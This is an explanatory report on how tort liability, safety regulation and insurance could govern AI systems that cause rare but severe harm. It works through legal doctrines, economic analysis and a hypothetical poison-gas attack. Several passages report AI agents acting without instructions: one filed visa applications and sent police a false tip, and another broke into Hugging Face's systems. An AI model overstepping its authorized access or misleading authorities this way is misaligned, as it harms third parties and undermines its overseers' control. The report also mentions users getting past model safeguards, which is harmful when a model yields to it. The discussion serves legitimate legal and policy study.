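# Liability and product-safety regulation for AI systems that cause rare but severe harm

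## What counts as rare but severe harm, and which laws deal with it?

Liability law and safety regulation are the two main legal responses to technologies that rarely fail but cause enormous damage when they do. Nuclear power, air travel and offshore oil drilling are long-standing examples. Lawmakers and legal scholars now ask how the same responses would work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose makers themselves warn of serious accidents. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterwards, while safety regulation sets requirements that companies must meet beforehand. Insurance and public compensation funds supplement both by providing money when an accident costs more than one company can pay.

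Rare but severe harm means damage that has a low probability per year or per use but a very large cost when it occurs, such as mass deaths or losses of a billion dollars or more. The billion-dollar threshold is a convention, and legislators in several American states have moved to set their own thresholds in statute. The combination of low probability and large cost makes such harm awkward to deal with. Suppose an installation has a one in ten thousand chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year, which a large company could easily pay. But almost every year costs nothing, and a year with an accident costs $100 billion. Until an accident happens, the company's accounts look healthy and there is no victim to sue it.

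### Single catastrophes and scattered harm

In a single catastrophe, such as a reactor meltdown, one event harms very many people. AI company executives seem to expect that a catastrophe of this kind involving AI would be a cyberattack. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately rehearsed their response to an attack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Axios cited no specific sources for this.

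Scattered harm, by contrast, comes from a failure that is rare per use but still kills people because the product has so many users. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to The Information. At that scale, a fault that killed one user in ten million each year would kill about a hundred people a year, and almost no users would notice it.

A small share of a chatbot's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as reported in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). With more than 800 million users, that came to some 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent, or slightly fewer than 600,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis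 or mania. These are counts of people in distress, and most of them may have come to no harm through the chatbot. But if it gave a dangerous answer to one in ten thousand of the 1.2 million, it would endanger 120 people every week.

Scattered harm is already the subject of lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen complaints against the company over two days in October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and their examples include encouragement of suicide, encouragement of violence, and dangerous medical advice. So far, these are only allegations.

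The distinction between scattered harm and a single catastrophe matters because scattered harm has identifiable victims, each claim is usually small enough for a large company to pay, and the cases accumulate until someone can study them. A single catastrophe may have no precedent. But millions of people use copies of the same model, so scattered harm would become a single catastrophe if a flaw took effect in every copy on the same day.

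### Three routes to harm

An AI system could cause damage on this scale because a person misuses it, because it malfunctions in a critical task, or because it acts in a way that nobody instructed. The categories roughly follow those of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries. (They also cover slow, society-wide effects such as job losses, which involve no accident and fall outside the subject here.)

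Misuse is the best documented route to severe harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to try to compromise American government systems (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Biological weapons are the graver worry. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

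An AI malfunction can cause severe harm without anyone intending it. The system might invent a fact, write faulty code or give misleading advice in a hospital or control room, where a mistake can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

The remaining route involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither had much effect, because officials never processed the incomplete forms and the tip went to spam. But Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, and Kahn reports that it had apparently found the incidents only recently,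 while searching old logs. In a more serious case in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

How far this route could lead is disputed. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for true loss of control, which they define as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Neither incident meets that definition. However, their evidence stops before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover what agents did in 2026.

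The three routes raise different legal problems. In cases of misuse, a human wrongdoer stands between the company and the victim, while a malfunction resembles an ordinary product defect. Harm from an agent that acts without instructions doesn't fit either pattern well.

### Developers, deployers, users and bystanders

Several parties are usually involved between the making of a model and an injury. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A deployer is a person or company that uses someone else's model in a service or operation, such as a bank that builds a customer-service agent on it. The user gives the system its instructions. A bystander has no dealings with any of these parties and may never have used an AI product.

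One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, and Anthropic was both developer and user when its research agent wrote to the police. But some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer then cannot recall the model and may not know who the deployers are.

Most victims of a single catastrophe would be bystanders. One of the private plaintiffs of October 2026 is already in that position. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Someone in his position can sue without having used the product or accepted its terms of service. As an article in Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not come from a contract,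 although a contract can sometimes limit it.

### Tort law: paying after the harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Congress can preempt, or displace, state law by passing a federal statute. The purposes of tort law are to compensate victims and to deter and punish dangerous conduct. The victim has to start the lawsuit, and can do so only after the harm. Tort law prevents harm only to the extent that companies expect lawsuits and take more care to avoid them.

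Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing, called the plaintiff, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the result. A claim against a driver who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian easily meets these requirements. Lost revenue is harder to recover because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses. That could matter a good deal after a cyberattack that closes thousands of businesses without causing physical damage.

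A company can breach its duty of care even if it follows common practice in its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. For example, the owner of a tiger must compensate anyone the animal mauls, however good the cage. American courts apply the same rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, and Porcaro takes a similar view. Ramakrishnan defends negligence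 as the better foundation for liability.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defect in a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes that it protects third parties as well as buyers. It is strict in that the plaintiff generally need not show that the seller was careless, but the plaintiff must still prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. American courts developed this rule in the mid-twentieth century in response to mass production. Justice Roger Traynor, quoted in a Lawfare article, observed that manufacturing processes were often valuable secrets, beyond the knowledge of the general public. This reasoning helps explain why lawyers now invoke the rule in AI cases.

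A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the actual loss. If a careless defendant does $3,000 of damage to a house, the owner gets $3,000. Courts can add money for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases they also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Weil would extend punitive damages to near misses, which are harmful events small enough to compensate that came from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe. The extra damages would charge the company for the disaster it happened to avoid.

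### Safety rules, approvals and funds

Product-safety rules apply before any harm occurs. A legislature or regulator sets requirements that companies must meet, and a breach can bring a penalty even if nobody gets hurt. These rules can be detailed. For example, Kierans and colleagues describe an aviation software standard, DO-178C, that requires documentation throughout the software's life so that the American and European aviation authorities can audit it. Rules for AI can apply either to a use or to a model, and the European Union's AI Act does both. It defines "high-risk" systems mainly by their intended uses, such as critical infrastructure or employment, and models with "systemic risk" by their capabilities. Legislators can also tie safety rules to liability through a safe harbour, which protects a party from liability if it has met stated conditions.

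Premarket approval bars a company from selling or using a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. New medicines and new airliner designs need this approval. It is a stronger form of control than an ordinary safety rule, which lets the company judge its own compliance and go ahead, with an inspection later or not at all. When approval is required, any delay or doubt keeps the product from being sold or used.

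Insurance and compensation funds secure money before an accident, through premiums, levies or a government guarantee, and pay victims afterwards. An insurer can also demand precautions before it agrees to cover a company. Nuclear power has the best-known scheme. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a liability cap, a legal ceiling on what a responsible party must pay for one accident, however much damage it does. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose that frontier AI developers carry strict but capped liability for catastrophes, together with exclusive liability, a rule that puts all liability for an accident on one party and frees its suppliers.

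Tort law is currently the main legal tool for governing frontier AI in the United States. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation developers face before releasing a model "anemic" and expects the common law of torts to govern the field until that changes.

### Four difficulties

The risk is hard to measure before harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict the risk it poses in use.

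When an AI system causes harm, the cause is hard to prove. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that no one can interpret, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) asks how a plaintiff could show that such a "black box" is defective.

The loss can exceed what anyone can pay. A company that could not pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a larger award no longer deters it. If its insurers could not pay either, the risk is uninsurable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover roughly $20 billion.

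Some losses cannot be compensated. Money cannot help a person who has died, and if AI caused human extinction, as some experts fear it could, there would be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it.

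## When should developers pay for harm afterwards, and when should rules bind them beforehand?

Economists judge accident law by how well it minimizes the sum of what people spend on avoiding accidents and the harm from accidents that still happen. On this view, some accidents are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out this theory, much of which he developed.

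### When a precaution is worth its cost

The Hand test applies the same reasoning to negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose that releasing an AI model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $50 million a year is worth taking.

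Developers can often take precautions in steps, and the test then applies to each step. If $20 million a year halved the risk and another $30 million removed the rest, the second step would still be worthwhile because it would avert another $50 million of expected harm. If the second step cost $60 million, the developer should stop after the first. The test treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, so the test probably understates how much precaution a catastrophe justifies.

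Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to take the $50 million precaution if the developer can pay for the harm and victims always sue. Under strict liability, a developer without the precaution would pay an average of $100 million a year, so the precaution is cheaper. Under negligence, a court applying the Hand test would find the developer careless for omitting the precaution, so the developer would face the same $100 million.

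But Shavell points out that a court needs to know more under negligence. It must establish the harm and who caused it, as it would under strict liability, and also work out which precautions were worthwhile. In the example, that depends on whether the yearly chance of disaster was above 1 in 20,000, the point at which expected harm equals $50 million. A court that put the chance at 1 in 30,000 would excuse the developer, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the gap between those two figures.

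### Care and the amount of activity

The harm from a risky activity depends on how much people do it as well as how carefully they do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses driving as an example. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and they hit more the further they drive. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so they ignore them when deciding whether to make a trip. Strict liability makes drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than its expected accident costs. A strictly liable taxi firm would raise its fares to cover accidents, and people would take fewer taxis.

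This makes no difference in the running example, because the precaution removes the whole risk. Suppose instead that it removes nine-tenths of the risk, leaving $10 million a year in expected harm. The precaution is still worth taking, since it costs $50 million and prevents $90 million in expected harm. But if the model earns only $55 million a year before safety costs, releasing it costs society more than it brings in: $50 million for the precaution and $10 million in remaining harm. Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution, owes nothing for the remaining harm and releases the model for a profit of $5 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm and would lose $5 million, so it holds the model back or looks for a safer design.

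That conclusion assumes that the developer's earnings measure everything society gains from the model. Ramakrishnan objects that AI brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer. If those people gained another $20 million a year, the release would be worthwhile, but strict liability would prevent it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would have governments subsidise such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Governments would then have to estimate the benefits, which may be as hard as estimating the risk.

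Strict liability also gives victims who expect compensation little reason to limit their own exposure to danger, even if courts can refuse to compensate careless victims. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability where restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. Most AI catastrophes seem to fit that description. Although a bank can keep backups against a cyberattack, a bystander can do very little about an engineered virus.

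### Four factors in the choice between liability and rules

A regulator could order the developer to take the $50 million precaution. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about accident risks in general, but each factor applies to frontier developers.

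One advantage of liability is that it relies less on what regulators know. A regulator has to know which precautions work and what they cost before it can write a sensible rule, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has reason to find out for itself. The gap in knowledge between companies and regulators is especially wide in AI, where the leading experts work inside the companies. But a developer that knows more overall can still underestimate a risk that the regulator understands better, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that a rule can correct this mistake. A government might understand a risk better than developers do if it had secret intelligence about a weapons programme or a group of hackers.

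Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer rules. A developer with less than $500 billion in assets would pay less than $50 million a year in damages on average, however large the harm, so it would save money by omitting the precaution. A regulator can require the precaution regardless of the developer's assets.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. If victims would sue only 40 per cent of the time, the developer's expected bill would fall to $40 million, and again the precaution would not pay. Shavell had in mind pollution that nobody could trace to its source, or harm spread too thinly for anyone to sue. Harm from AI can be similarly hard to trace. Hackers may conceal which model they used, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agent in the Hugging Face break-in. Weil is more optimistic and expects harm from AI to be much easier to trace than harm from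 greenhouse gases, though not perfectly so. That seems right when a user dies after talking to a chatbot, since the company may have a record of the conversation, but it is less convincing when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

Administrative cost is harder to assess. Shavell's dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the legal and other costs of liability come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. But those costs arise only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to be paid every year, which favours liability when accidents are rare. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect. In the running example, the precaution saves society $50 million a year after its own cost. If liability alone would not lead a developer to take it, inspection is worthwhile as long as it costs less than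 $50 million a year per developer.

Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern the typical tort, while rules should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. This suggests leaving much of the scattered harm from AI to the courts, at least where victims can identify the cause and the company can pay. A single AI catastrophe would have most of the features that favor rules.

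### The case for putting liability at the centre

Weil disagrees with that division. He argues that the central problem with frontier AI is that developers and their customers get the benefits while other people bear much of the risk, and that liability corrects this directly. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which in his account presents tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

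Gabriel Weil's main argument for liability is that it does not require a government to know how to make AI safe. Regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so no set of rules could guarantee safety short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a developer that believes a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. He wants the developer to consider waiting six months for better tools for inspecting the model, even if no rule requires it to.

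Weil also expects strict liability to encourage safety research. A negligence standard would require only established precautions, so a developer that had adopted them would gain little from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, every reduction in risk would save the developer money. Shavell makes the same point about research in general, which courts find hard to include in a standard of reasonable care.

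A tax on risk would have some of the same advantages. Shavell observes that a company can often afford a tax equal to the expected harm even when it could not pay for the harm itself. In the running example, the tax would be $100 million a year, and the developer could avoid it by taking the precaution. Weil rejects such a tax for AI because no one can say how much a particular decision by a developer adds to the risk, whereas economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Courts would have more information, since they would know how a particular system had failed.

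In *The limits of liability*, however, Weil (2024) acknowledges that companies will underinvest in safety research because their competitors can use the results for free. He also concedes that developers might move to countries with weaker liability, and that officials who use AI respond more to political pressure than to lawsuits. He proposes punitive damages after near misses to deal with uninsurable risks, but accepts that this would not work if catastrophes came without smaller failures first.

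Competitive races also limit what liability can do. Weil describes a developer that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up. The leading company then hurries and takes less care. If the leader's model causes a disaster, no court could reasonably hold the developer that published the details responsible. Liability may not slow the leader either. Suppose being first to market is worth $1 billion a year to the winner. Rushing would then be profitable even if it added $100 million a year in expected liability, although society may gain very little from one company winning instead of another. A rule requiring every competitor to take the same precaution would remove the advantage of skipping it, at least among companies within the regulator's reach.

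### The case for regulation first

Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation since 2024. In September of that year he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he says they are now emerging, citing Anthropic's statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

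Ramakrishnan's most distinctive argument is that liability can discourage developers from looking for harm. A developer that investigates whether its model has hurt people may produce evidence for the victims' lawyers, and one that publishes the results may invite lawsuits. Many industries have this problem, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He considers several remedies, such as extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to look for the harm or hire independent auditors, but doubts that they would be enough. He also thinks that liability fails when the harm would bankrupt the developer.

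Ramakrishnan would therefore legally require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check their work. This partly answers Weil's objection that regulators do not know how to make AI safe, because they need that knowledge to prescribe a particular safeguard but not to require tests and inspect the results. They would still have to decide what to do when the tests were inconclusive.

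Agencies also take time to set up, while courts are already open. The American law professors Abraham and Sharkey make this case in a podcast recorded in November 2026, *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. In *Untangling AI Liability*, they maintain that existing tort principles, with minor changes at most, can resolve many of the apparent difficulties. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective without reconstructing how the model reached its answer. Abraham and Sharkey would apply different rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability, to different uses of AI.

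Early lawsuits lend this some support. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in August 2025 without waiting for a new statute. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If that is true, the lawsuit revealed something a regulator would want to know. But the family could sue only after a death. Weil also worries that judges will develop the law too slowly, and wants legislatures to settle liability rules early, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay.

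### Why most scholars want both

Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept a mixture of liability and regulation, but disagree about which to rely on more. In 1983, Shavell gave a general reason for combining them. A regulator that cannot tell how much harm each company might cause has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability varies with the harm each company might cause, but it is too weak if companies cannot pay or might escape a lawsuit.

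Suppose a second developer's model has the same 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident, but the accident would cost only $200 billion. Its expected harm is $20 million a year, so the $50 million precaution is not worthwhile. A rule that imposed the precaution on both developers would cost $100 million a year. It would be better if only the more dangerous developer took the precaution, which would bring the total cost to $70 million, including the second developer's $20 million of expected harm. Liability would produce that outcome if both developers could pay and victims always sued.

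In Shavell's analysis, when regulation and liability are combined, the best minimum standard is usually lower than the one a regulator would choose if it were acting alone. Liability then leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. But if they have too little money or too good a chance of escaping a lawsuit, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as high as it would if there were no liability.

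Rules for frontier AI would therefore have to be the main protection against catastrophes that no developer could pay for, and would have to make developers look for dangers and report them. Liability would have to compensate victims of smaller accidents, deal with hazards the regulator had missed, and reward developers for doing more than the rules require.

These tasks conflict if a developer that follows the rules can no longer be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because mistakes by courts can discourage valuable activity, complying with regulation should sometimes limit liability. Weil told AXRP that he welcomes useful safety rules only if the legislation states that they do not displace tort claims. A complete safe harbour would make a developer's costs more predictable, but it would also remove the financial reason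 to do more than the rules require. That is a serious loss when the regulator knows less than the developer about what can go wrong.

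## Could victims of an AI disaster win under existing American tort law?

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry wants to release a toxic gas in a crowded railway station. His first attempts to produce the gas fail. He then turns to a general-purpose AI model, gets past its safeguards with a trick that other users have described online, and corrects his mistakes with its help. The attack kills him and 300 other people. He leaves no money, so the victims' families sue the company that trained the model and runs the chatbot.

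Victims could claim negligence, strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, and product liability, and their lawyers would probably try all three. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer for the research organisation RAND, describes how tort law applies to models that cause large-scale harm or are used to cause it. Plaintiffs have since begun to test this law in court.

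The closest real case concerns a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. According to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

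### Duty and breach

Lawfare's article concludes that the general duty of reasonable care already gives frontier developers considerable exposure to negligence claims. But tort law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI's defence in Joshi's case fits the general rule. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

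*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarises several answers from Joshi's lawyers. They argue that ChatGPT should have alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police. They also accuse OpenAI of negligent entrustment because it could have suspended the gunman's account. Under that doctrine, an adult who hands a dangerous object to a child is liable for what follows. Finally, they allege that ChatGPT took part in the planning. This last kind of allegation would help the railway families most, because it concerns what the company supplied rather than a rescue it failed to attempt. The rule about strangers' crimes gives much less protection to someone who has added to the danger.

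To prove breach, the families must name a precaution that the company should have taken. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is likely to be extremely difficult, and that under current law plaintiffs cannot simply argue that the company should not have built or deployed the system. The railway families have an easier case than most because the trick was already public. They can argue that the company should have blocked it, or should have had a filter that recognised questions about toxic gases however the user phrased them. If nobody had known about the flaw, they might have been unable to name a precaution.

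Industry custom would influence the jury without binding it. If other leading developers had blocked the trick within a week and this one took three months, the families would have strong evidence of carelessness. If nobody had blocked it, the company would argue that it had done as much as its competitors, but the tugboat owner with no radio made the same argument and lost. Kierans and colleagues assume that courts can base the duty of care on standards and reasonable practice, judged with knowledge of the particular risk. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so industry practice may mean the habits of four or five companies competing with one another.

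A developer's own safety policy can also become evidence against it. Suppose a company promised to test whether each new model could help with chemical weapons, then skipped the test to meet a launch date. Most American courts would let the jury hear about the promise but would not treat breaking it as negligence in itself, because companies could then reduce their liability by promising less. The promise would still show that the company knew of the danger and thought the test was feasible. Consumer-protection law can be harsher, because a misleading promise may itself be the violation. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

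### Would the attack have happened anyway?

To prove factual cause, the families must show a more than 50% chance that the attack would not have killed their relatives if the company had taken the missing precaution. Courts often calculate this probability in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, and the same calculation works here.

Suppose the model's help raised the man's chance of success from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Of every 30 attacks that succeeded with such help, 20 would have failed without it. The chance that the help made the difference is therefore 20 in 30, or 67 per cent, and the families win on this point. If the help raised his chance from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, the figure is only 10 in 30, and they lose. In general, the help must have more than doubled the chance of success for the families to win on this point. A model that made many attacks somewhat more likely to succeed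 could therefore cause many deaths without its developer losing a case.

To prove causation, the families have to compare what happened with what would have happened if this company had taken the precaution, not with a world without AI. If a better filter would only have sent the man to a rival's model with the same weakness, or to an open-weight model with no filter, he might have succeeded just as easily. The case against any one company therefore gets harder to prove as the number of capable models grows.

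OpenAI has already begun to argue this. Its spokesman, quoted in Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet. Joshi's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the injuries, according to CyberScoop. Some states use that wording, but it rarely helps a plaintiff whose injury would have happened anyway.

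The railway families have a better case than Joshi on this point. Anyone can find out how a handgun works or when a student union is busy, but the man in the railway station had tried to make the gas and failed. The company's logs might show which mistakes the model corrected. Even so, each family must prove that the model's help caused its own relative's death. If the man could have killed 50 people without that help, the company will say that nobody can tell which of the victims those 50 would have been.

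### When the crime breaks the chain

Even a company that carelessly helped to cause the deaths could escape liability through proximate cause, which limits how far legal responsibility extends. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which shifts responsibility entirely to the criminal. The important exception is for foreseeable crimes, especially when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys in the street can be liable if a burglar uses them.

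The AI company would certainly cite *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing that killed 168 people. Victims sued the makers of the ammonium nitrate they believed the bombers had used, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims. The court reasoned that building such a bomb was so complicated that very few people could do it, so the makers had no reason to expect it. But an AI model that helps amateurs through the complicated parts undermines that reasoning.

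The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a decision more helpful to victims. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines, airport security companies and Boeing, because a crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers reach the cockpit. That was a preliminary ruling by a trial court. Juries can also be sympathetic to victims. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a jury assigned 68 per cent of the fault to the complex's owner, the Port Authority, for its poor security, and 32 per cent to the terrorists. New York's highest court later threw out the verdict because the Port Authority, as a public body, had governmental immunity, a defence that no private AI company would have.

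Frontier developers are in a weaker position than the fertiliser makers. They test whether their models can help with chemical and biological weapons, publish the results and add safeguards, so they would struggle to convince a court that they had not foreseen a poison-gas attack. OpenAI can more plausibly say that it did not foresee what a particular student would do, but the law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

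Police might close the area around the station for weeks, but nearby shops and restaurants with no physical damage usually could not recover their lost income in negligence. Courts fear that allowing such claims would let every customer, supplier and employee affected by a single accident sue, with no clear limit. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

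### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Under strict liability, the families would not have to identify a missing precaution. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous. Most judges start from the *Restatements of Torts*, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second *Restatement* lists six factors: whether the risk of harm is high, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. A court weighs the factors together and need not find all six.

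Weil compares frontier models to dynamite and wild animals. The potential harm from a frontier model is enormous, and nobody can yet remove the risk by being careful, because developers do not fully understand or control what they build. Training these models is also uncommon, since only a few companies do it. Weil suggests that courts could apply strict liability to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties".

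But a judge could look at the use of AI models instead of their training, and chatbot use is common. The commentary to the third *Restatement* treats electricity lines as common even though few companies run them, because the lines are everywhere. The location factor matters little for software, and the social value of AI is large and disputed. As for reasonable care, Judge Richard Posner held in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) that shipping a toxic chemical through Chicago was not abnormally dangerous, since careful handling could have prevented the leak. In the railway case, the families' negligence claim would rest on a precaution that could have prevented the attack, and the company would cite that claim to argue that its activity was not abnormally dangerous either.

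Strict liability is even harder to establish when a terrorist causes the harm. The third *Restatement* replaces the six factors with two requirements: the activity must be uncommon, and it must create a highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". A terrorist who releases poison gas is not exercising reasonable care, so the attack does not show that the risk would exist if everyone did. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to gun makers on similar grounds, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns.

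*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) is a precedent on the other side. Thieves deliberately blew up a store of explosives in Alaska, and the state's Supreme Court still held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable. But those companies had kept the explosives in their own possession. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer whose dangerous unreleased model was stolen or escaped its control, so the doctrine fits accidents in training better than misuse by a customer. Joshi's lawyers do not use the doctrine in any of the counts Rinkerman lists.

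### Is a model a product, and what would make it defective?

The families' remaining claim is that the model was a defective product. Under the *Restatement*'s volume on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A car whose fuel tank bursts in slow collisions has a defective design if moving the tank would have been cheap and effective. Weighing the cost of an alternative against the risk it would reduce resembles the Hand test, so strict liability for design defects is less strict than its name suggests.

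States differ on what each side must prove in a design-defect case. California lets plaintiffs show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design. Most of the leading chatbot cases are in these two states, where these rules help the plaintiffs.

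An alternative design may be hard to identify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. If no line of code produced the answer, a plaintiff cannot propose rewriting one. This seems less of a problem when the proposed design is a safeguard outside the model. A filter that blocks answers about toxic gases, or a system that flags an account after repeated attempts to get them, is an identifiable design that an expert can test. Evidence that another company's model refused the same questions would also help the plaintiff. The defendant could reply that a stricter filter would also turn away chemists, doctors and worried parents.

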